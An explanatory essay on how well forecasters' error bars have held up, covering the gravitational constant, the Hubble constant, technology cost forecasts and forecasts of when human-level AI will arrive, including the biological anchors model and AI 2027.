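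The main alternative to multiplying the stated errors is to add a further error to each. The analyst assumes that each laboratory has an unexplained error, drawn from a Normal curve with standard deviation τ, and chooses τ so that the enlarged errors match the scatter of the results. Each laboratory's total error is then √(u² + τ²), where u is the error it stated. In the earlier example of four laboratories reporting 100 ± 1, 104 ± 1, 99 ± 2 and 106 ± 2, a standard formula gives τ = 2.6. The errors of 1 and 2 become 2.8 and 3.3, and the average is 102.2 ± 1.5, compared with 102.1 ± 1.4 using Birge's multiplier.

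The two methods differ more for G, because some stated errors are over ten times larger than others. One common version of the additive method gives τ = 0.00056. This raises the error of the most precise measurements from 0.00008 to 0.00057, but that of the least precise only from 0.00099 to 0.0011. The precise measurements lose most of their extra influence, and the average moves from 6.67429 to 6.67399. Multiplying every error by 3.5 would leave the relative weights unchanged and raise the least precise error to 0.0035, though nothing suggests that error was badly understated.

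Merkatas and colleagues also developed a version that gives measurements far from the average more dark uncertainty than those near it. Their estimate was 6.67408 ± 0.00024. These methods also miss shared errors, so *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on measurement in semiconductor manufacturing, treats an estimate of dark uncertainty as a lower bound.

The record of official values of G suggests that enlarging the errors was right. In the 1980s, the accepted value was 6.6726, about 0.025% below today's value. APS News' *New Measurements of G Deepen Uncertainties About its Value* (1995) gives the uncertainty of that earlier value as 0.01%. For 2010, *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2012) reports that the committee multiplied the errors of 11 measurements by 14. The result, which Physics Today (2014) quotes as 6.67384 ± 0.00080, was 0.6 stated errors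 from today's value. Without the multiplier, it would have been eight errors away. However, 14 was more than the scatter required, since a factor of about 5 would have brought the Birge ratio down to one. The comparison with today's value is also a weak test, because that value relies on many of the same measurements.

### Hiding the result until the end

A better test came in 2026, after Stephan Schlamminger and his team at NIST had spent ten years repeating the BIPM experiment with the same torsion balance, which measures the pull between metal cylinders from the twist of a thin strip. *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as the first replication of a high-precision measurement of G.

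NIST reports that Schlamminger worried about unconsciously steering the result towards the French value. His colleague Patrick Abbott therefore subtracted a secret number from the weights of some of the masses and sealed the number in an envelope. The team was about to open the envelope in 2022 when Schlamminger realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it at a conference in July 2024. The team then analysed the data for two more years, with the answer no longer hidden, and published 6.67387. This is 0.0235% below the French result, a gap about ten times the error the French team had stated.

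Like Fermilab's, the blinding guarded against the team steering the result, but not against undetected faults. The team measured G with copper and with sapphire masses, and in two modes of operation. *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (Kumar, 2026) lists the four results, which range from 6.67264 to 6.67402. The results disagree 2.9 times as much as their stated errors imply, even after allowing for the errors they share.

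Kumar also used the new results to test a correction based on past errors. Kumar estimated from 15 of the 16 earlier measurements that stated errors had been too small by a factor of 2.97. The estimate excluded the French measurement because it used the same apparatus. If both the old and new errors are multiplied by this factor, a disagreement as large as the one observed would arise 38% of the time. If only the old average's error is multiplied, the chance falls to about 1 in 4 million. The correction therefore accounts for the disagreement only if we assume that the new experiment understated its errors about as badly as the earlier ones did.

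The new value can also be compared with estimates published before the team finished.

| Estimate of G | Value and standard error | Distance to the 2026 result, in those errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 measurements, errors as stated | 6.67430 ± 0.00004 | 11 |
| Official value, errors multiplied by 3.9 | 6.67430 ± 0.00015 | 2.9 |
| Same dark uncertainty added to each | 6.67399 ± 0.00025 | 0.5 |
| More dark uncertainty for outlying results | 6.67408 ± 0.00024 | 0.9 |

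The new measurement has its own error, so these distances somewhat overstate the failures. The additive estimates did best, but one new result isn't enough to show which method is better. Kumar found that multiplying fitted the 16 older measurements slightly better than adding did. Terry Quinn, who led the French experiment, told Scientific American in *One scientist’s 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity* that for most purposes the official value "is as good as we need at the moment".

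### The Hubble constant

Astronomers face a harder version of the problem with the Hubble constant, the present expansion rate of the universe. They can measure it from the distances and speeds of galaxies, or infer it from radiation left over from the early universe, using the standard model of cosmology. *The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues, 2025) gives 73.50 ± 0.81 for the first method and 67.24 ± 0.35 for the second, in kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.3 million light years). The gap is 7.1 combined standard errors, so either the standard model is wrong or at least one of the error bars is much too narrow.

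The history of the constant makes understated errors plausible. López-Corredoira (2024), in *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars*, examined 163 values published between 1976 and 2019. Of these, 11.7% were more than three stated errors from the weighted average, when the Normal curve predicts 0.27%. López-Corredoira fitted a curve to the record and used it to convert stated gaps into the Normal deviations that are equally rare:

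equivalent deviation = 0.83 × (stated deviation)^0.62

A gap of 4.4 standard errors, which drew wide attention in 2019, becomes 2.1. The 2025 gap of 7.1 becomes 2.8, which should occur about once in 180 cases, far more often than the Normal curve suggests. Among Bailey's constants, about one difference in 20 was that large.

This correction may go too far. If the standard model is wrong, the two methods should give different answers, and López-Corredoira's record would count part of that real difference as measurement error. Error bars have also improved. The Birge ratio is 1.9 for all 163 values and 1.5 for those published after 2000. But *The Hubble Tension Survey* (2023) found that understated errors were still common between 2012 and 2022.

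Casertano and colleagues took some precautions against choosing data to suit the answer. About 40 specialists, including members of competing groups, voted on which methods to use in the main estimate before calculating anything, and agreed to publish the result whatever it was. This safeguard was weaker than the sealed envelope at NIST, because they already knew the separate results of many of the methods. They also recalculated the constant without individual methods. Replacing the supernovae with measurements based on galaxies changed the result by less than 0.1, so a fault in the supernova data alone can't explain a gap of more than 6. A fault in the nearby distances that calibrate most of the methods could still shift all of those methods together.

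## Forecasts of technology and its costs, 1930s to today

Most technology predictions lack the error bars that usually come with measurements. They consist of an event and perhaps a date, without a range or a probability. Reviewers can count how many came true, but they can't calculate coverage. Forecasts of a technology's cost are easier to test, because costs are numbers recorded every year.

### Scored lists of predictions

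In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had the list scored for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that eight judges independently rated each prediction from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This rule was strict, since a prediction failed if seven judges gave it a 2 ("Okay") and the eighth gave it a 3 ("Not Yet"). About 45% of the predictions passed. The best included direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation.

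A hit rate of 45% shows overconfidence only if the forecasters expected more than 45% of the events to happen. Kahn and Wiener gave no percentages for individual items. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion arguing for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. They may have expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations to happen, or meant only that most had a good chance. Muehlhauser favors the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, give or take a factor of five. Those odds correspond to probabilities of 17% to 83%, so everything on the main list should have been above 83%. Kahn and Wiener look overconfident on either reading, but much more so on the first.

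Accuracy also varied by field. Albright found that about 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half of the whole list. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay describes the same contrast. Someone in 1966 who extrapolated the pace of progress would have expected far more advances in materials, transport and drugs than happened, and too few only in electronics.

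Other reviewers report different hit rates, partly because they counted different things. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that less than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts did little better than anyone else, and predictions that nothing would change were about as accurate as predictions of change. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that only 4 of 40 "breakthrough" technologies chosen by MIT's *Technology Review* had passed $10 billion in sales. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, judged the accuracy of 1990s forecasts for 2020 to be "respectably high", though they made that judgment two years before the forecast date.

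*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. It also found that predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late. That comparison leaves out predictions that never came true, because the error in a date can be measured only if the event eventually happened.

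### Are the famous failures a fair sample?

Many arguments about technology forecasting rely on a few famous mistakes. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine", and by some accounts Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 and produced one within four years. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and he flew in 1903. The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky use these cases to argue against relying on experts who call a technology impossible or distant.

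The essay *Failures in technology forecasting?* agrees with much of that conclusion but questions the evidence. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a method, so the prediction helped cause its own failure. When someone asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", he said ten percent, and events with a 10% chance do happen. Wright's prediction is known only from his own 1908 speech, when he had an obvious reason to make his success sound surprising. More importantly, anyone looking for mistakes could have found four such cases whether experts are right 1% of the time or 99%.

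Commenters on the essay replied that when a forecast fails and nobody expected it to, technology looks less predictable. One added that an expert who says "remote" and means a ten percent chance misleads listeners as badly as one who is wrong. These are good reasons not to treat an expert's denial as a guarantee, but they don't address the objection about sampling. The scored lists are better evidence of how often predictions fail, because they include the successes.

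### A random walk with drift

Many technologies get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year, a generalised form of Moore's law, which originally described the number of transistors on a chip. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this pattern into a forecasting method that also calculates its own error bars. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift:

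log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and a drift of −0.10 means costs fall by about 10% a year. The shocks are random, with a standard deviation K, called the volatility. They are also permanent, so if a shortage leaves this year's price 5% higher than expected, next year's forecast starts from the higher price. A forecaster who instead fits a straight line to the logs of past costs assumes prices will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

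Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly changes and wants to forecast h years ahead. The central forecast is the latest log cost plus h times the average past change. It can be wrong because new shocks will arrive and because the average past change is only an estimate of the drift. If the shocks are independent, their variances add up, so h of them contribute K²h. The average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying that average by h multiplies its variance by h². The total is

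variance of the forecast error = K² × (h + h²/m)

The second term is larger than the first when the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover. With five past changes and a horizon of 20 years, the terms are 20 and 80, so four fifths of the variance comes from not knowing the trend.

The forecaster also has to estimate K, and five changes may by chance vary less than usual. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by replacing the Normal curve with a Student-t curve that has m − 1 degrees of freedom (the ν of Bailey's curves). Its tails are heavy because there is little data, and they shrink as m grows.

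With m = 5 and h = 5, the bracket is 5 + 25/5 = 10, so the standard error is √10 K, or about 3.2K. A 95% interval on a t curve with four degrees of freedom extends 2.78 standard errors each way, or 8.8K. A forecaster who treated the drift and volatility as known would extend the interval 1.96 × √5 K = 4.4K each way, half as far. Uncertainty about the drift and uncertainty about the volatility each widen the interval by a factor of about 1.4.

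For example, if a product costs $100 today and its drift and volatility are estimated at −0.10 and 0.10, the central forecast of its cost in five years is $61.

| What the forecaster treats as known | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Drift and volatility | $39 to $94 |
| Volatility only | $33 to $113 |
| Neither | $25 to $146 |

Unlike the last interval, the first excludes a price rise. Even if costs follow this random walk, intervals calculated the first way will contain only about 76% of outcomes.

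### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the method with hindcasts, which are forecasts of past values made using only earlier data. Their 53 technologies included transistors, memory chips, solar panels, polystyrene, milk and Japanese beer. For each technology, they started from every possible year, estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts in total. They divided each error by the size the formula predicted, much like a normalised deviation, so that they could pool errors across technologies.

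The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Intervals therefore needed to be about 1.4 times as wide, which changes the interval in the last row of the table to $18 to $210. If the errors otherwise had the predicted shape, the 95% intervals that allow for unknown drift and volatility would have contained about 88% of outcomes, and those that treat both as known only about 62%.

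Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to correlation between one year's change and the next. If a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another, shocks cancel out less than independent ones would. Their corrected model carries a fraction θ of each year's shock into the following year. With long records and distant horizons, this multiplies the variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or 1.9 when θ is 0.63. At that value, predicted and actual errors agreed well at nearly every horizon from one to 20 years. At horizons of one and two years, the actual errors were somewhat larger than predicted, but still within the range expected from chance. The shape of the error distribution also matched the prediction, with little sign of tails heavier than those of the t curve.

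This agreement is partly built in, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the errors. But a single value had to fit 20 horizons, so a good fit was not guaranteed. When they estimated θ directly from the cost records, the average was only about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. The larger value probably also makes up for other faults in the model, such as its failure to allow for changing trends.

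The choice of technologies may also have made the method look more accurate than it was. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to leave out. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, though fewer technologies had records long enough to test this.

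Two other results help with choosing an interval. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, so most trends seem to have been fairly stable. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. On average, volatility was about 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, both on the log scale. Volatility would therefore be about 0.06 for a technology improving by 0.05 a year and 0.40 for one improving by 0.50.

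Farmer and Lafond also forecast the future price of solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year but gave a roughly 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. For 2026, their formula gives a central forecast of $0.22 and a 95% interval of about $0.04 to $1.20, in 2013 dollars. In the mid-2020s, modules sold for around $0.10 a watt in China and a little under $0.30 in the United States, or roughly $0.07 to $0.21 in 2013 dollars. Both prices are inside the interval and below the central forecast. However, the interval is wide, with a top 30 times its bottom, and a single technology is a weak test.

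### Experience curves

Costs may fall because manufacturers gain experience, not simply because time passes. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Forecasters call this Wright's law, or an experience curve. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports a fall of about 23% per doubling for solar modules.

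Lafond and colleagues replaced the drift in the random walk with a multiple of the yearly growth in cumulative production. If production grows at a steady rate, the error formula stays the same. If future production grows twice as fast as in the past, the second term quadruples, because any error in the estimated effect of experience is multiplied by twice as much growth. With m = 5 and h = 5, the bracket rises from 10 to 25 and the interval becomes 1.6 times as wide.

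In hindcasts on 51 technologies, experience curves did only slightly better than a time trend. When one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar one. Lafond and colleagues explain that cumulative production, as a running total, grows smoothly even when yearly output fluctuates, so it carries almost the same information as the date. The test used actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have, so even the small advantage is probably overstated. The earlier *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six cost-forecasting laws on 62 technologies and ranked Wright's law first.

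Experience curves are more useful to a government deciding whether to subsidise production, provided that production causes costs to fall, which neither hindcast establishes. The choice of curve also adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows this for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. Even with the same learning rate, projected costs differ materially depending on whether manufacturers learn from each other across regions and designs.

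### What experts expected energy to cost

Energy planners often ask experts for cost ranges, especially for new technologies with little data. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked such ranges, and ranges from models based on time trends and experience curves, against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that took part in the study, these were 90% ranges and the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead.

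For five of the six technologies, the central cost forecasts were too high, whether they came from experts or models. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the errors share a cause, and the six technologies are closer to one test than six. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic. Lithium-ion battery packs cost roughly $800 per kilowatt-hour in 2013 and a little over $100 in 2025.

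Some energy forecasts have been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Lowering those forecasts because solar forecasts had been too pessimistic would have made them worse.

In 2015, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 specialists about the future cost of wind power (*Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, 2016). Costs then fell much faster than the specialists had predicted. Experts in a second survey, in 2020, expected future costs to be about half what the first group had predicted (*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*).

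The second group's ranges may still have been too narrow. Their central forecast was that costs would fall by 37 to 49% by 2050, depending on the type of wind farm. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that their low-cost case was a fall of 54 to 64%, with a 10% chance that costs would end up even lower. Costs in that case are only about 30% below the central forecast. Applying Farmer and Lafond's formula to 20 years of Danish turbine prices gives a 10% chance that turbines will cost less than half its central forecast after 30 years. The comparison is rough because turbines are only part of the cost of wind power. But Meng and colleagues also found that experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than those from models.

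Cost forecasts may be better if experts don't have to estimate costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much it has to be customised for each site, then looked up how fast costs had fallen for similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped 83 to 100% with actual costs. They ran this test after the costs were known, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

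### When the trend changes

Farmer and Lafond assume that a technology's drift and volatility stay constant. They acknowledge that some trends in their data changed abruptly, but they don't model these breaks. The breaks still increased the hindcast errors, and therefore the value of θ that matched them. The corrected intervals thus allow only for breaks about as large and as common as those in the 53 records.

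A longer record can make a forecast interval more likely to miss after the trend changes. Suppose costs have fallen by 0.10 a year on the log scale, with a volatility of 0.10, and the rate of decline then doubles. After ten years, the log of the cost will typically be 1.0 lower than forecast. For a forecaster with 33 past changes, the corrected standard error is 0.49, which puts the typical outcome at the edge of the 95% interval, so the interval will miss about half the time. With only five past changes, the standard error is 0.71 and the t distribution is wider, so the typical outcome is only halfway to the edge. More data narrow the interval because they give a more precise estimate of the old trend, even though that trend no longer holds.

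Forecasters who spot a break can discard the data from before it. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026), a study of space launch costs, reports a test suggesting that the experience curve became steeper around 2010. Its central scenario therefore assumes that the total mass launched will keep growing at its average rate since then. In that scenario, the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit would fall from about $3,800 today to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 in 2040. Starting in 2010 instead of 1957 leaves about 15 yearly changes to work from instead of 68. Under the simple random walk, this makes a 15-year interval nearly 30% wider. That figure doesn't account for the chance that the forecaster picked the wrong break or that another one will come before 2040.

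## Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, 1957 to 2026

Human-level AI will arrive only once, so forecasts of its arrival can't be checked every year as forecasts of launch costs can. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which was also plainly wrong by 1985. Most later forecasts name dates that are still ahead, or ranges that run well past today, so nobody can yet calculate their coverage.

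### Testing a date before it arrives

Analysts can score a forecaster's predictions of intermediate milestones before the final date arrives. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2060 may also have predicted when AI would write a good school essay or win a mathematics contest. If the milestones keep arriving earlier than predicted, the forecaster has underestimated the pace of progress. But milestones are little help in judging how much further AI has to go. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect human-level AI to be far off because they distrust benchmarks as a measure of progress, not because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly. Such a person could forecast every score correctly and still be wrong about the final date, or the reverse.

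Analysts can also compare how far a forecaster's median later moved with the range first stated. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2032. If the median later moves to 2032, the forecaster will then give arrival by 2032 a 50% chance. The forecaster should therefore now give that move at most a 20% chance, because 20% × 50% already accounts for the full 10%. In general, the chance that the median will ever move as early as a given date is at most twice the probability now given to arrival by that date, and it is usually lower.

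The median forecast also moves later with each year that passes without human-level AI, because that year is no longer a possible arrival date. A median that moves earlier therefore reflects news strong enough to outweigh this effect.

If a forecaster fails the test, either the first range was too narrow or the forecaster later overreacted, and no one can tell which until the event happens. Forecasters can also pass the test by refusing to change their minds.

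### Ninety-five early predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions about AI for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). Of the 257 they found, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern as newer ones, and experts' predictions looked no different from amateurs'.

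If people in every decade say "about twenty years", the median predicted date moves one year later for each year that passes. A forecaster who knew only that AI hadn't arrived yet might push back their date in the same way. Most of the 95 forecasts were single dates without a range, so we can't tell from them how uncertain the forecasters felt. The collection probably also leaves out many people who thought AI was centuries away, since they had little reason to publish a date.

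### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has run the largest surveys of people who publish at AI conferences. The first, in 2016, had 352 respondents, and the 2023 survey had 2,778. Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, and others gave the chance of it by three given years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to each person's three answers and averaged the distributions.

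In the 2016 survey, respondents on average gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date had barely changed by the 2022 survey. By the next survey, a year later, it had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the think tank RAND. ChatGPT came out between the two later surveys. Their respondents were not all the same people, so some of the shift may come from differences in who answered.

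The average still passes the movement test easily, because 2047 lies well inside the range given in 2016. This is partly because the respondents disagreed so much. In 2016 the median forecast was 30 years away for researchers from Asia and 74 for those from North America. Averaging their probabilities builds this disagreement into the range, as it did for the two cost experts whose ranges didn't overlap. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that individual researchers' ranges were wide enough.

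The wording of the question affects forecasts more than the passage of seven years. Respondents asked for the probability by a given year gave later forecasts than those asked to name a year. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such framing at 10 to 15 years. Some respondents were also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable. Their median answer in 2023 was 2116, 69 years later than the median for "every task". Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. But respondents were told to ignore adoption and estimate when machines could be built to do each occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

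The 2116 date also depends partly on the fitted curves. Respondents given fixed years were asked about dates no more than 50 years ahead, so for anyone who gave less than 50% by then, their median comes from extending the curve. The question's wording acts like a systematic error, which a larger survey doesn't reduce.

Milestones from the 2016 survey have come both early and late. The median date for a good high-school essay was 2026, and chatbots could write one by 2023. The largest errors were on mathematics, where respondents expected progress to take decades longer than it did. They expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition around 2050, but it did so by the end of 2025. They expected AI to routinely prove theorems fit for top journals by about 2060. In mid-2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) described AI proving dozens of specialised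 theorems. Robots missed the median date of 2022 for folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant, and AI missed the median date of 2019 for beating the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds.

### How biological anchors worked

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published the most influential forecast of that period, *Draft report on AI timelines*. It estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution. The general idea dates back at least to 1988, when Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict it for the late 2020s.

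Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system using the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several biological quantities as guides, or "anchors", and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Computation it is based on | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain does between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Short neural network | Training a roughly brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 20% |
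| Medium neural network | The same, with tasks lasting hours to days | 30% |
| Long neural network | The same, with tasks lasting weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains did over evolutionary history | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the other 10% covers the chance that all the anchors are too low. Each anchor was a spread of values, so the mixture gave a probability distribution for the computation required.

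Cotra then projected how much computation the largest AI developers could buy each year, based on chip prices and how much they would be willing to spend. She also allowed for better algorithms, which reduce the computation needed for the same result. Multiplying the growth in computation by the gain from better algorithms gives the growth in effective compute. The chance of transformative AI being affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below that year's effective compute. The model gave a 10% chance by about 2032, 50% by about 2052 and 75% by about 2085.

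### What biological anchors got wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared these inputs, and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with data from the research group Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports the comparison. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices, but they left out the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was on algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to grow 1.3-fold a year but which grew 3.0-fold. This error accounts for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

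Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source measured image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. That adjustment caused about a third of the error in her estimate of algorithmic progress. The rest came from relying on a source that didn't represent frontier AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the source used an easy task, and algorithms had improved much faster on hard ones.

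To see how much this input mattered, suppose that AI in 2020 had a trillionth of the effective compute required, and that growth stays constant.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson assumed | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected to 3.0-fold | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |
| Algorithmic progress raised to sixfold | 21.6-fold | 9 |

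Cotra's own dates were later than the first row suggests, partly because her model assumed that growth in spending would slow. The last row uses a newer estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025), which puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. This estimate is based on benchmark scores, so it may not measure quite the same thing as the threefold one. But if it is right, the "corrected" value was itself only about half the true rate, and algorithms account for about 85% of the original error.

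Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead the AI safety group Apollo Research, identified the underlying fault in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Hobbhahn, 2022). He objected that the model used single values for the rates at which computation got cheaper and algorithms improved, when it should have used distributions that change over time. Most of the gap of more than 50 years between the model's 10% and 75% dates therefore came from the anchors, its estimates of how much computation was required. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors cancelled out, and using only the most plausible one would have left the estimate almost unchanged.

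Hobbhahn changed the inputs and got a median of 2036. He also published a personal forecast in which he tried to allow for uncertainty missing from the model. It had a median of 2041 and a 10% chance by 2028. By December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier.

Crox later put the corrected inputs into Davidson's version of the model and got 2030, close to many current forecasts. Astral Codex Ten takes this as evidence that the method was sound and that one bad input spoiled it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Davidson's version also lets AI speed up AI research, so the result doesn't show what Cotra's own model would have given. The corrections also came after five more years of data, and nobody knew in 2020 which input would turn out to be wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky had criticised the forecast more broadly. He argued that the anchors had little to do with how AI would be built,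 and that people would probably find a new approach before the 2050s if the current one took that long. The current approach has advanced much faster than Cotra expected, so his preference for earlier dates looks right so far, though the new approach he expected hasn't appeared.

The original model gave arrival by 2030 a chance of about 8%. By the rule above, a coherent forecaster would have given at most a 16% chance that the median would ever move that early. The result is poor but not damning. If transformative AI does arrive in 2030, it will have taken 10 years, 3.2 times as fast as the median forecast of 32. The lower end of the 80% range was 12 years, or 2.7 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, the lower half of the range would have needed to be only about 20% wider to include 2030. Treating the growth rate as uncertain would probably have widened it enough.

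Defenders of the method have said that people expected too much of it. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argues that the forecast was useful for setting limits on the date. But anyone who used it that way in 2020 would have relied on the early end of the range, which is the part that now looks most doubtful.

### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, came with a forecast that did treat most of its inputs as uncertain. In *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic predicted when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their models extended the trend in time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. The other started from a benchmark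 of AI research tasks and added estimates of the time needed to go from those tasks to real work. They then adjusted the results for anything the models left out.

| Forecast for a superhuman coder | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, time-horizon model, April 2025 | 2027 | 2025 to 2039 |
| Lifland, time-horizon model, May 2025 | 2029 | 2026 to 2052 |
| Lifland, benchmark model, April 2025 | 2028 | 2025 to after 2050 |
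| Lifland, benchmark model, May 2025 | 2030 | 2026 to 2095 |
| Lifland, adjusted, April 2025 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic, adjusted, April 2025 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Three professional forecasters, adjusted, April 2025 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

These ranges are wide, and so were the ranges for some of the inputs. Lifland gave an 80% range of one month to 1,200 years for the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Even so, within about a month, changes to the model moved the upper end of his time-horizon forecast from 2039 to 2052.

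A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code and found that some of the most important choices had no range. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40 to 45% chance to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

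On this curve the time horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029, whatever its value in 2025. When one reader set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026. The original model included no uncertainty in the 10% figure. Titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit the past data, and their forecasts for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

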